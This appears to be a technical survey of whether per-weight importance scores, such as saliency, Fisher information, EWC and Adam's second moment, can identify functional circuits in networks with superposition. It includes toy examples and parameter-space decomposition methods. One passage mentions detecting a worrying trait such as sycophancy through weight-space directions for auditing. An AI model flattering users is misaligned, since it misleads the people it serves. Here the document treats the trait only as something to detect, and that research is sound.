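# Can Parameter-Level Importance Measures Track Functional Circuits in Networks with Superposition?

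## Weights, circuits and superposition

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Training sets these automatically through many small corrections, so nobody knows in advance what any one weight is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs by looking inside them for parts with recognisable jobs. Separately, engineers have long given each weight an importance score, a single number that estimates how much the weight matters. Whether such a score can identify the weights behind one particular job depends on how networks store what they learn.

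### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output can compute the absolute value of a number x. One hidden neuron computes ReLU(x) and the other computes ReLU(−x), where ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output adds the two. The network has four weights. The two leading into the hidden neurons are 1 and −1, and the two leading out are both 1. For an input of 3, the hidden neurons take the values 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For −3, they take the values 0 and 3, and the output is also 3. These hidden values are called activations. They depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

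A loss measures how wrong the network is, for instance by averaging the squared difference between its output and the right answer over many examples. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Ablation is a cruder method, in which a researcher removes a part of the network, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value, and sees what changes. Ablating the weight that leads out of the first hidden neuron makes the output wrong for every positive input and doesn't affect the output for negative ones. The gradient doesn't reflect this. Because the finished network makes no errors, the gradient of its loss is zero at all four weights, even though removing any one of them would make the output wrong for half the inputs. Importance scores therefore tend to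 use other quantities, such as Fisher information, which averages the squared sensitivity of a model's log-probabilities to each weight.

### Features and circuits

The vocabulary for larger networks comes mostly from work on vision. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and found many neurons that respond to something a person can name, such as a curve at a certain angle or the head of a dog. They called such a property a feature and proposed that a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons, which is sometimes just one neuron. They defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. For example, a five-by-five grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one for the same orientation, and the positive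 weights in the grid trace out the curve.

Neither "feature" nor "circuit" has a settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) adds that some features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) judged the definition of a circuit to be even less clear than that of a feature. Here it is useful to define a circuit loosely as the part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation, wherever that part lies.

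A circuit need not match the architecture's divisions. InceptionV1's circuit for dog heads spans four layers, with separate pathways for heads facing left and right. Single neurons are also unreliable units of analysis. One in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues pointed out that such "polysemantic" neurons make weights hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections.

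Language models also have attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), researchers trained very small language models on text with more incompatible word patterns than the models had heads. Training spread each pattern over at least two heads, so studying one head alone would have been misleading.

*Zoom In* describes a layer of InceptionV1 that contains a clean car detector, followed by a layer that spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. The paper calls this superposition and suggests that it may let the network use fewer neurons, because later layers can still tell which of the two is present as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

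### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a model small enough to show superposition happening. It takes a list x of five numbers, one per feature, squeezes the list into two hidden numbers, h = Wx, and tries to rebuild the original from them:

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a table of ten weights with two rows and five columns, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b holds an adjustable constant, or bias, for each output. Column i, written Wᵢ, is the direction in the two-dimensional hidden space that represents feature i. In the training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, each weighted by the importance of its feature.

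When all five features are always active, the model learns perpendicular directions for the two most important ones and does not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity it represents four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In a version of the model without the ReLU, the loss behaves like a sum of two kinds of terms. Terms of the form Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² penalize failing to represent feature i, and terms of the form Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)² penalize each pair of features whose directions overlap, where I is the importance. With these penalties, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss. The ReLU makes overlap less harmful because it sets negative contributions from overlap to zero, and a negative bias removes small positive ones too.

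The pentagon shows how well this can work. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and all other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. Every direction has a squared length of 1.45 in this example, and every output has a bias of −0.45. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its own output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its two neighbours receive 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45, which is zero, and the two far features receive negative numbers, which the ReLU turns into zero. The reconstruction is perfect. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, they point in nearly opposite directions and cancel, so both outputs drop to zero. Feature 2, which lies between them and is absent from the input, comes out at 0.45. This is a bad mistake, but at 90% sparsity features 1 and 3 are active together in only one input in a hundred.

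The effect also occurs in larger versions of the model. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same model on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active in an average input. At every width they tried, the model represented more features than it had dimensions, although the narrow models left some features out entirely. Elhage and colleagues also showed that small networks can compute in superposition as well as store features in it, by training some to take the absolute values of more features than they had neurons. Researchers disagree about how common superposition is in full-sized networks, and some think it is rarer than the toy model suggests.

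### From shared dimensions to shared weights

In the plain toy model, the features share dimensions but not weights, because each of the ten weights sits in a column that belongs to a single feature. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) treats the five columns as the model's true mechanisms, since ablating a column hardly affects the output unless its feature is active. But this model only copies features. Layers in a working network have to turn some features into others, and their weights then no longer separate by feature.

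Suppose two successive layers each represent five features in two dimensions. There are 25 possible connections from features in the first layer to features in the second, but the matrix between the layers has only four weights. Anthropic worked out in 2023 that this matrix is roughly the sum of contributions from the desired connections. A connection from a feature with direction v to one with direction u contributes uvᵀ multiplied by the connection's strength. If v points at 72 degrees and u at 144, a connection of strength 1 adds −0.25 and −0.77 to the top row of the matrix and 0.18 and 0.56 to the bottom row. This connection changes all four weights, and the other connections are stored in the same four, an arrangement called weight superposition.

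Chrisman and colleagues deliberately made circuits share weights by training the toy architecture to output mixtures of its input features instead of copies. The weights leading to the first output had to carry a contribution from every input feature. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives an even starker example. Two features share one dimension, one as its positive direction and the other as its negative, and the network must double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, so it belongs wholly to two circuits, and no score attached to it can divide it between them. This example led Olah, Turner and Conerly to doubt the 2023 formula's assumption that shared weights are always simple sums of contributions.

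Researchers multiply matrices out to see the connections that a squeezed matrix implies. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this idea for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one therefore gives the direct effect of the first on the second, and the entries of this product are called virtual weights. In the toy model, the virtual weights are the 25 entries of WᵀW. They cannot vary independently because they are all computed from the ten weights in W. Changing one weight in feature 1's column generally changes every virtual weight to or from feature 1.

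The mismatch is far greater in a real language model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, wrote out the virtual weights between the words, positions, features and outputs of a one-layer transformer. The model has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights. Some of these are interference weights, by-products of superposition that do nothing for the model's predictions or make them worse. Editing a single parameter cannot delete a single virtual weight, because each virtual weight is a product of whole rows and columns that other virtual weights also use. A parameter's importance score therefore measures something different from a score for a connection between features.

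### Why score single weights at all

The oldest use of importance scores is pruning, which means deleting weights to make a network smaller or faster. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed roughly ninety percent of a vision model's parameters and, with some retraining, lost no accuracy. A second use is preserving old skills. Training a network on a new task tends to overwrite what it learned on earlier ones, and scores can identify the weights that should stay fixed.

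Removing an unwanted behavior by editing a model's weights requires knowing which weights produce it and what else those weights do. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* attempts this kind of editing with whole directions in the space of weights. The researchers trained one copy of a model towards a behavior and another towards its opposite, then subtracted one set of weight changes from the other. Moving a model along the resulting direction changed traits such as sycophancy. They also found preliminary evidence that such directions can reveal a worrying trait as it emerges in training, without anyone having to find an input on which the model misbehaves.

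That last result is relevant to auditing, the inspection of a model for things its makers did not intend. An auditor who could read the weights would not need to have thought of the right test question. But most of the structure found so far is in activations, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) treats the structure of the parameters themselves as the open question.

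Pruning requires only that the low-scoring weights can be removed without harm, and a score can meet that requirement without showing which of the remaining weights work together. The claim that a score tracks circuits is much stronger, and it can be split into four tests.

1. The score depends on the function and not on how it is written in weights. In the absolute-value network, multiply the weight into the first hidden neuron by ten and divide the weight out of it by ten. The output is the same for every input, yet two weights that were equal now differ by a factor of a hundred, and a ranking by size has changed for no good reason. Transformers have a similar freedom on a larger scale. As Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021, one can rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior at all.

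2. A high score means that the weight serves a circuit. It is not enough that the weight has a large effect on the output, since noise can have one too. Ablating the weight should damage a computation that the network performs to some purpose.

3. Scores sort weights into the right groups. For the pentagon the right answer is five groups of two weights, one group per column. A score that comes out high for all ten is correct about each of them and useless for the sorting. Computing the score separately on different kinds of input gives it a better chance, though where circuits share weights the right groups will overlap, and the method has to allow for that.

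4. Acting on the high-scoring weights changes one function and spares the others. Olah and colleagues set this standard for circuits in 2020, when they wrote that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Chrisman and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on the five-feature toy model, using directions they had learned from its gradients. Moving the weights along the direction for one feature mainly changed the outputs for inputs that contained the feature, with a small effect on inputs whose features overlapped with it. Moving far enough switched the computation off. The equivalent experiment for an importance score is to ablate or alter the weights that score highest for one skill, and then to measure the other skills as carefully as the one under attack.

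## The case for scoring weights one at a time

Weights are the only parts of a trained network that anyone can change directly. Each weight has a definite value, and deleting it has a definite effect on the loss, whereas researchers may disagree about where one circuit ends and the next begins. For more than thirty years, engineers have defined a weight's importance as how much the loss rises when they delete or alter it, and a good score estimates that rise with little computation. If they compute the score on data from a single task, it should identify the weights that the task depends on. The approach needs no theory of features, its main formula has a clean derivation, and people still use it to prune and retrain networks.

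### Predicting the cost of a deletion

The simplest score is a weight's size. Engineers delete the weights closest to zero and keep the rest. Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, objected that size is only a stand-in for the effect on the loss. Measuring that effect directly would mean deleting each weight in turn and testing the network again every time, so they estimated it. If a single weight changes by a small amount δ, the loss changes by about

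gδ + ½hδ²

where g is the gradient at that weight and h is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weight moves. At the end of training g is zero. Deleting a weight w changes it by −w, so the predicted cost, which they called the saliency, is ½hw².

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is close to quadratic all the way from w to zero. Adding up saliencies to predict the effect of many deletions also assumes that the deletions don't interact. This last assumption fails in the absolute-value network. Suppose its inputs are 3 and −3, equally often, and the loss is half the squared error. Each of the four weights affects the output on half the inputs, at a rate of 3 per unit of weight, so the curvature at each is 9/2 = 4.5 and every saliency is 2.25. Deleting any one weight turns an output of 3 into 0 on half the inputs, which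 raises the average loss by exactly 2.25. Deleting both weights on the path through the first neuron raises the loss by the same 2.25, not the 4.5 their saliencies add up to, because the first deletion has already cut the path.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network with 2,578 adjustable parameters that read handwritten zip codes. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of size. Random deletion raised it so much that the curve didn't fit on the chart. The summed saliencies predicted the actual error well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. With retraining, the network could lose 1,500 parameters and perform almost as before.

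They also plotted the saliencies of an earlier network with 10,000 parameters and found, to their surprise, that whole groups of weights could be removed. Removing the second-to-last layer halved the number of parameters and raised the squared error on the training data tenfold, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits. The layer's importance therefore depended on how performance was measured, and the same is true of any importance score computed from a loss.

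Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, argued that scoring by size and scoring by saliency both often remove the wrong weights. Their method accounted for interactions by using all the second derivatives, including those for pairs of weights. However, the number of entries in the matrix of these derivatives grows with the square of the number of weights. The matrix would have over eight trillion entries for the one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters that Turner and colleagues studied. The diagonal is appealing because it has only one entry per weight.

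A score that needs less computation multiplies a weight w by its gradient g. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) defined importance as the squared change in loss after a deletion and approximated it by (gw)². Since g averages out to zero in a trained network, they calculated (gw)² on small batches of examples and averaged the results. This average equals w² times the average squared gradient, so it ranks weights just as the saliency does if the average squared gradient is a fair substitute for the curvature. In large image classifiers, the rank correlation between their scores and the measured effect of removal was over 93%. Removing 30% of the parameters of one classifier, ResNet-101, lowered its accuracy by 0.02%. These figures are for filters, which are groups of weights that together form one neuron's pattern detector, so they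 don't establish that the score is as accurate for individual weights.

Researchers still use the same formulas. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) lists size, curvature, and weight times gradient as its importance metrics. According to *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026), many pruning methods now rely on first-order gradients, and the main complaint about them is the time and memory needed to compute the gradients.

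### Fisher information

Curvature depends on the labels in the data, and away from a minimum it can be negative, which makes no sense for an importance score. Fisher information avoids both problems by measuring how much the model's own predictions change when a weight changes.

For an input x, the model assigns a probability p(y) to each possible output y. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a second set of predictions q has moved from p. It is the average of log p(y) − log q(y), with y drawn from p, and it is zero when the two agree. Now change one weight by δ. Write u for the rate at which log p(y) changes with that weight, and u′ for the rate at which u itself changes. Then

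log q(y) ≈ log p(y) + δu + ½δ²u′

and the KL divergence is approximately −δ·E[u] − ½δ²·E[u′], where E stands for the average over outputs drawn from the model.

The first term vanishes. Since u is the derivative of p divided by p, the average of u is the sum of the derivatives of all the probabilities. Probabilities always add up to 1, so this sum is zero whatever the weight. Differentiating the equation E[u] = 0 once more gives E[u²] + E[u′] = 0, which means that −E[u′] can be replaced by E[u²]. What remains is

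KL ≈ ½δ²·E[u²]

Averaging E[u²] over inputs gives the weight's Fisher information, F. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) points out that the full Fisher matrix is exactly the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. F is the weight's diagonal entry in that matrix, so it measures only how much the predictions change if this weight alone moves a little.

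F can't be negative, and computing it takes only first derivatives. If a network outputs a number f and we model the right answer as f plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, F is the average of (∂f/∂w)². In the absolute-value network, F is 4.5 for each weight, the same as the curvature.

### True and empirical Fisher

The outputs y in this derivation are sampled from the model's own predictions. Many programs instead use the labels in the training data and compute the average squared gradient of the loss, which machine-learning researchers call the empirical Fisher. Despite the name, it is not a sample estimate of the true Fisher, because the labels are not sampled from the model.

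The true and empirical Fisher can differ greatly even in a model with one weight. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−w). Then u is 1 − p for a yes and −p for a no, and the true Fisher is p(1 − p). If p is 0.99 and 99% of the labels are yes, the true and empirical Fisher are both 0.0099. If every label is yes, the true Fisher is still 0.0099, but the empirical Fisher is (0.01)² = 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller. With all-yes labels, this ratio grows as the model becomes more confident in yes.

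Kunstner and colleagues showed that the empirical Fisher and the curvature agree at a minimum if the model can represent the true distribution of the data and has seen enough data for its size. They thought both conditions were unlikely to hold for large networks, which can fit their training data almost perfectly. In such networks the empirical Fisher shrinks towards zero, while the curvature generally does not. In regression, this happens because the empirical Fisher multiplies each example's contribution by its squared error. A weight that serves a perfectly learned skill therefore gets a score of zero, so the circuits that work best would be the hardest to find.

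The variance of the gradient is closely related to the empirical Fisher. The variance of any set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. For the gradients that different examples produce at one weight, the average of the squares is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, and the average is the gradient of the whole loss, which is zero at a minimum. The gradient variance therefore equals the empirical Fisher diagonal at a minimum, and elsewhere it is smaller by the squared average gradient. Molchanov and colleagues also derived this but identified the variance with the expected Fisher information, a step that requires labels distributed as the model predicts.

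### Protecting old skills

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, made Fisher scores popular. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, wanted a network to learn new tasks without losing old ones. After the first task they stored each weight's value, θᵢ*, and its Fisher score, Fᵢ. While training on the next task they minimized

L_new + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

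where L_new is the loss on the new task and λ sets how much the old one counts. They compared the penalty to springs that tie every weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most. It also has a statistical reading, in which the old task leaves a bell curve of plausible values for every weight and a high Fisher score means a narrow one.

They tested how well the penalty prevents forgetting, and also whether different weights scored high on different tasks. Each task used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently. When only a small square in the middle of the image was shuffled, the scores for two tasks overlapped heavily in every layer. When nearly the whole image was shuffled, the overlap fell in the early layers but stayed high near the output, where both tasks need the same ten digit labels. This is the expected pattern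 if the scores follow function, and it is some of the better evidence for scoring single weights. However, the test compares whole tasks layer by layer, which is far coarser than separating circuits within a task.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained an agent to play the video game Breakout and added random noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher scores did less harm than noise spread evenly. But noise confined to weights that should not have mattered at all, according to their Fisher scores, did just as much harm as the noise concentrated on low-scoring weights. They concluded that their method underestimated the importance of some weights.

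Their paper did not specify which version of the Fisher they had used. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) reports that it was the true Fisher. Popular software libraries compute a cruder version, squaring the combined gradient of a batch of examples instead of each example's gradient. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five versions on five small image-sorting tasks learned in sequence. Final accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 84.9% with the exact Fisher, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 83.4% with the batched version. Van de Ven recommends the exact calculation, which takes little computation because 500 examples were enough to reach 84.6%. But the standard errors were about 0.7 points, so the gap between versions is not decisive. On an easier benchmark, there was no real difference between versions when λ was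 tuned separately for each.

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, scored weights during training instead of afterwards. A small change Δθ in one weight changes the loss by about gΔθ. Summing −gΔθ over all the steps of training gives ω, the share of the total improvement that the weight's movement produced. The final score is

Ω = ω / (D² + ξ)

where D is the weight's overall change during the task and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The division has a purpose. If the loss is a quadratic bowl with curvature h, and one weight rolls a distance D to the bottom, the loss falls by ½hD². Dividing by D² leaves ½h, so the score recovers the curvature.

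In practice, though, the score works because of a bias in how it is computed. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, noticed that programs use the same batch of examples to choose a step and to estimate the gradient along it. The step and the estimate therefore share the same noise, so multiplying them squares the noise, and its variance accumulates in ω. On a sequence of image tasks, the original score reached 74.4% accuracy, the score without the bias reached 72.5%, and the bias alone reached 75.1%. The bias makes the score roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. Benzing found the same relation for Memory Aware Synapses, a third popular score, which measures how sensitive the network's output is to each weight.

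Researchers who started from different ideas all ended up with scores close to the Fisher, which counts in its favor. But Synaptic Intelligence performed well for years while its official explanation was wrong, so a score's practical success is weak evidence for what it measures.

Both methods are still used well beyond the benchmarks they were developed on. The supplement to *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes EWC with the diagonal Fisher, and *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses a running version of Synaptic Intelligence as its comparison method.

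### Fisher scores from the optimizer

Most networks now train with Adam or a variant of it. Adam is an optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into steps. For every weight, it keeps a running average, v, of the squared batch gradient and divides the weight's steps by √v. The empirical Fisher is also an average of squared gradients, so Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) asked in *Fishers for Free?* whether v could serve as the importance score without extra computation.

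Adam's v differs from the Fisher in two ways. First, Adam averages the gradients in a batch before squaring, whereas the Fisher squares each example's gradient before averaging. Near a minimum, the gradients of different examples largely cancel, so for batches of B independent examples v is about B times smaller. This doesn't change the ranking of weights, but it matters in EWC, where the size of the score determines how strongly each weight is pulled back toward its old value. Second, v includes gradients from earlier in training, when the weights had other values.

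Li and colleagues took six published experiments that used the Fisher diagonal and substituted v. For each they also ran a baseline that needed neither. Five of the results are accuracies in percent:

| Use of the score | Empirical Fisher | Adam's v | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight language models into one | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 (plain averaging) |
| Merging text classifiers by a second method | 93.99 | 94.00 | 93.88 (plain averaging) |
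| Deleting 75% of an image classifier's weights | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 (random deletion) |
| Keeping only selected fine-tuned weights and resetting the others | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 (random selection) |
| Learning ten sets of image classes in sequence with EWC | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.82 (no penalty) |

The sixth experiment used scores to choose a helpful task for preliminary training, and neither estimate was consistently better. Computing the Fisher took from 2.5 seconds to more than 14 hours, depending on the experiment, while loading v from disk took less than a second.

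The substitution holds up well in the table, but some comparisons make both scores look better than they are. Random deletion is a weak baseline for pruning, since ranking weights by size also takes almost no extra computation. In one merging experiment, the three methods perform about the same. Li and colleagues write that v did slightly better than the Fisher in EWC, but in their detailed results the Fisher is ahead on all three benchmarks they chose. In a harder test with shuffled digits, the network had to recognise digits from every task without knowing which task an image came from. It reached 29.6% with v, 48.3% with the Fisher and 46.7% with no protection.

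Li and colleagues knew of no earlier work that used v in place of the Fisher as a measure of importance. But Benzing had already used √v as a score in 2020, and it reached 74.1% on the image tasks where Synaptic Intelligence reached 74.4%. Since the two groups' results agree, v probably carries much of the same information as the empirical Fisher. The agreement also suggests that pruning and merging work about as well with a rough score as with a careful one, so success in these applications doesn't show how precisely either score locates a function.

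### Weights that stay still

A rougher heuristic rates a weight as more important the less it moves during training, on the assumption that the loss keeps important weights in place while unimportant ones drift. Whether this assumption is right depends on the noise in training.

Take a single direction in which the loss is a quadratic bowl with curvature h. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the network by the learning rate η times a noisy gradient, where the noise has variance s². Each step shrinks the distance to the bottom by a factor of 1 − ηh and adds fresh noise. Once the fluctuations have settled, their variance V must satisfy

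V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s²

so that V = ηs² / [h(2 − ηh)], or about ηs²/2h when ηh is small. This assumes a constant learning rate, no momentum, and noise that has a constant strength and is independent from step to step. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solved the quadratic case exactly, with and without momentum, and found that large learning rates produce much bigger fluctuations than the usual continuous-time approximation predicts.

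If the noise is equally strong in every direction, V is proportional to 1/h, which *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) gives as the known result. A direction with a hundred times the curvature then has a hundredth of the variance, and the heuristic works. But the noise in SGD comes from differences between examples, and its variance is the gradient variance. At a minimum of the loss, this equals the empirical Fisher, which in turn equals the curvature when the model describes its data well. Setting s² = ch, for some constant c, gives V ≈ ηc/2, which doesn't depend on curvature, so all directions fluctuate equally. Stillness is therefore uninformative under the same conditions that make gradient variance a good importance score.

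Real training can depart from both cases. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) cites measurements in which the weights fluctuated more in directions of higher curvature, the opposite of what the heuristic assumes. Adam's division by √v largely cancels the size of the gradient, as Kunstner and colleagues note, so the distance a weight travels depends less on how steep the loss is.

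Dead weights are a simpler problem for the stillness test. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every training input, the weights that feed it have no gradient and no noise, so they don't move unless something else, such as weight decay, moves them. The stillness test would therefore rank them as the most important weights in the network. Synaptic Intelligence avoids this mistake because it divides a weight's contribution to reducing the loss by the squared distance the weight moved, and a dead weight contributes nothing. Small movement is informative only when combined with a measure of the movement's effect.

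### One weight, two circuits

A network with a single weight m can show how much a perfectly accurate score leaves out. It resembles the network of Olah, Turner and Conerly in which two features share one dimension:

y₁ = ReLU(m(x₁ − x₂))
y₂ = ReLU(−m(x₁ − x₂))

Suppose that x₁ equals 1 on 9% of inputs, x₂ equals 1 on a different 1%, and both are otherwise zero. The network multiplies each feature by m = 2 and sends it to its own output, so y₁ is m and y₂ is zero when x₁ is present, and the reverse is true when x₂ is present.

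With Gaussian noise of variance 1 on each output, the Fisher information of m is the average over inputs of (∂y₁/∂m)² + (∂y₂/∂m)². The first term is 1 on 9% of inputs, the second is 1 on 1% of inputs, and both are zero the rest of the time. So

F = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10

This number is an accurate guide to pruning. It predicts that deleting m will raise the average loss by ½ × 0.10 × 2² = 0.2, which is correct, since the deletion adds a loss of 2 on a tenth of the inputs. EWC would also penalize changes to m with the right strength for the two features combined.

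But a weight that served a single circuit on 10% of inputs would also score 0.10, so nobody could tell from the score that m serves two circuits, or that one is needed nine times as often as the other. The rare circuit contributes only a tenth of m's score. If that circuit had its own weight, also with a value of 2, the weight would score 0.01 and be an early candidate for deletion, even though losing it would completely destroy the circuit's function.

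Someone who already knew about the two features could compute the Fisher separately on the inputs that contain each one. Both scores would be 1, which correctly shows that m matters equally to x₁ and x₂ when they occur. But this method requires a list of functions to check before scoring begins. The scores also can't distinguish a weight that belongs to two circuits from one that belongs to a single general circuit, because either weight could score 1 on both kinds of input.

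## The case for directions in parameter space

Even when two circuits share every weight, changing the weights along one direction in parameter space can remove one circuit and leave the other intact. For example, suppose a network computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where feature A is the input (1, 1) and feature B is the input (1, −1). If the weights are 3 and 1, the output is 4 for A and 2 for B. Deleting a single weight can't remove the response to B while preserving the response to A. Without w₂ both outputs become 3, and without w₁ they become 1 and −1. But subtracting (1, −1) from the weights changes them to 2 and 2, which keeps the output for A at 4 and reduces the output for B to 0.

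The weights (3, 1) are the sum of two parts, (2, 2) and (1, −1). The first produces the whole response to A and none of the response to B, and the second does the opposite. Scores for single weights don't reveal this split. Scoring each feature's inputs separately doesn't help either, because both weights have a Fisher information of 1 on inputs with A and 1 on inputs with B.

Some researchers therefore look for mechanisms among directions like (1, 1) and (1, −1). They write all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, which is a point in parameter space, and treat a mechanism as a vector in that space. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of the fact that the sky is blue. They contend that a single vector in parameter space implements this fact, even though the network may spread it over many neurons in several layers.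 Changing the weights along this vector changes the output when the network uses the fact, but removing the vector should make no difference on any other input.

### No more operations than weights

Lucius Bushnaq, who has helped develop several methods for finding such vectors, argues that superposition lets a network have more features than neurons, but not more independent operations than weights. Circuits can share weights, as those for A and B do, but each independent operation takes some information to specify, and only the weights can store it. In the two-weight network, a third feature could enter as (1, 0), and the network would represent it as well as the other two. Its output, though, can only be 3, halfway between the outputs for A and B, unless one of those outputs changes too.

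If this is right, there is a limit to how many mechanisms a network can contain, and several theorists have worked out how close a network could get to it. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes networks with n neurons per layer that imitate sparse logical circuits about n^1.5 wide. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extends the idea from logic gates to whole small networks. Some of the mathematics in that second paper was wrong, because errors grew too fast over several layers, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) presents a corrected design.

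The corrected design packs T small networks, each with d neurons per layer, into a large network with D neurons per layer. It copies each neuron of a small network into several neurons of the large one, chosen so that two neurons from different small networks share at most one. The next layer reads the original neuron's value by averaging its copies, which reduces the effect of interference in any one copy. Each weight matrix of the large network is a sum of T contributions, one per circuit.

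Most of the noise comes from circuits that are not in use. Their activations are zero, but their weights are still there, and errors can pass through them and back into the active circuits from the second layer onwards. If z circuits are active at once, the typical error stays below the signal only when

√(zT) · d/D

is small. This limits T to roughly D²/d², and to less as more circuits are active at once. Since a small network has about d² weights per layer and the large one has D², the small networks can't have more weights in total than the large one. The number of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with D.

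In practice, it is hard to get close to this limit. *Rotations in Superposition* describes a hand-coded network with D = 1,000 and 557 circuits of width 4, each of which rotates a two-dimensional vector. Leaving out constants, the formula would allow 62,500 circuits. With 557, the average active circuit did better than guessing for only the first three of five rotations. Together, the circuits have about 9,000 weights per layer, while each layer of the network has a million. Bushnaq expects trained models to stay far below one circuit per weight too. In early attempts to decompose GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, he rarely found more rank-one pieces of circuit than a layer has neurons.

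The counting argument limits how many independent circuits a network can have, but it doesn't show that a trained network consists of separable circuits at all. Answering that question requires methods that try to find them.

### Factorizing Fisher information

One such method keeps the interactions that a score for a single weight leaves out. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, use the full Fisher matrix. If all the weights move at once by a small vector δ, the predictions on an input x shift by

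KL ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ

where F(x) has a row and a column for every weight. Its diagonal contains the usual scores for that input, and its other entries record how pairs of weights act together.

The two-weight network shows why it helps to compute a separate Fisher matrix F for each example. For an input with feature A, the rows of F are (1, 1) and (1, 1). For an input with feature B, they are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the two features are equally common, the average matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which assigns the same importance to every direction. The two mechanisms therefore can't be identified from the averaged matrix, even though it is the complete Fisher matrix.

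NPEFF approximates each example's matrix as a weighted sum of components hhᵀ, with the vectors h shared across all examples. It alternates between adjusting each example's weights, which can be zero but not negative, and changing the vectors slightly to reduce the remaining error. An example can use several components at once, whereas an earlier approach, clustering the gradients of different examples, puts each example into a single group.

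Matena and Raffel tested NPEFF on a language model with 360 million parameters, whose Fisher matrix for a single example would have more than 10¹⁷ entries. They stored a few gradient vectors per example instead of the full matrix, using a random projection to compress each vector to between 8,000 and 16,000 numbers. To turn a component back into a direction in parameter space, they used compressed sensing, which can recover a long vector from a short summary if most of the vector's entries are near zero. This assumption may not hold for a mechanism in superposition, which could involve every weight in a matrix.

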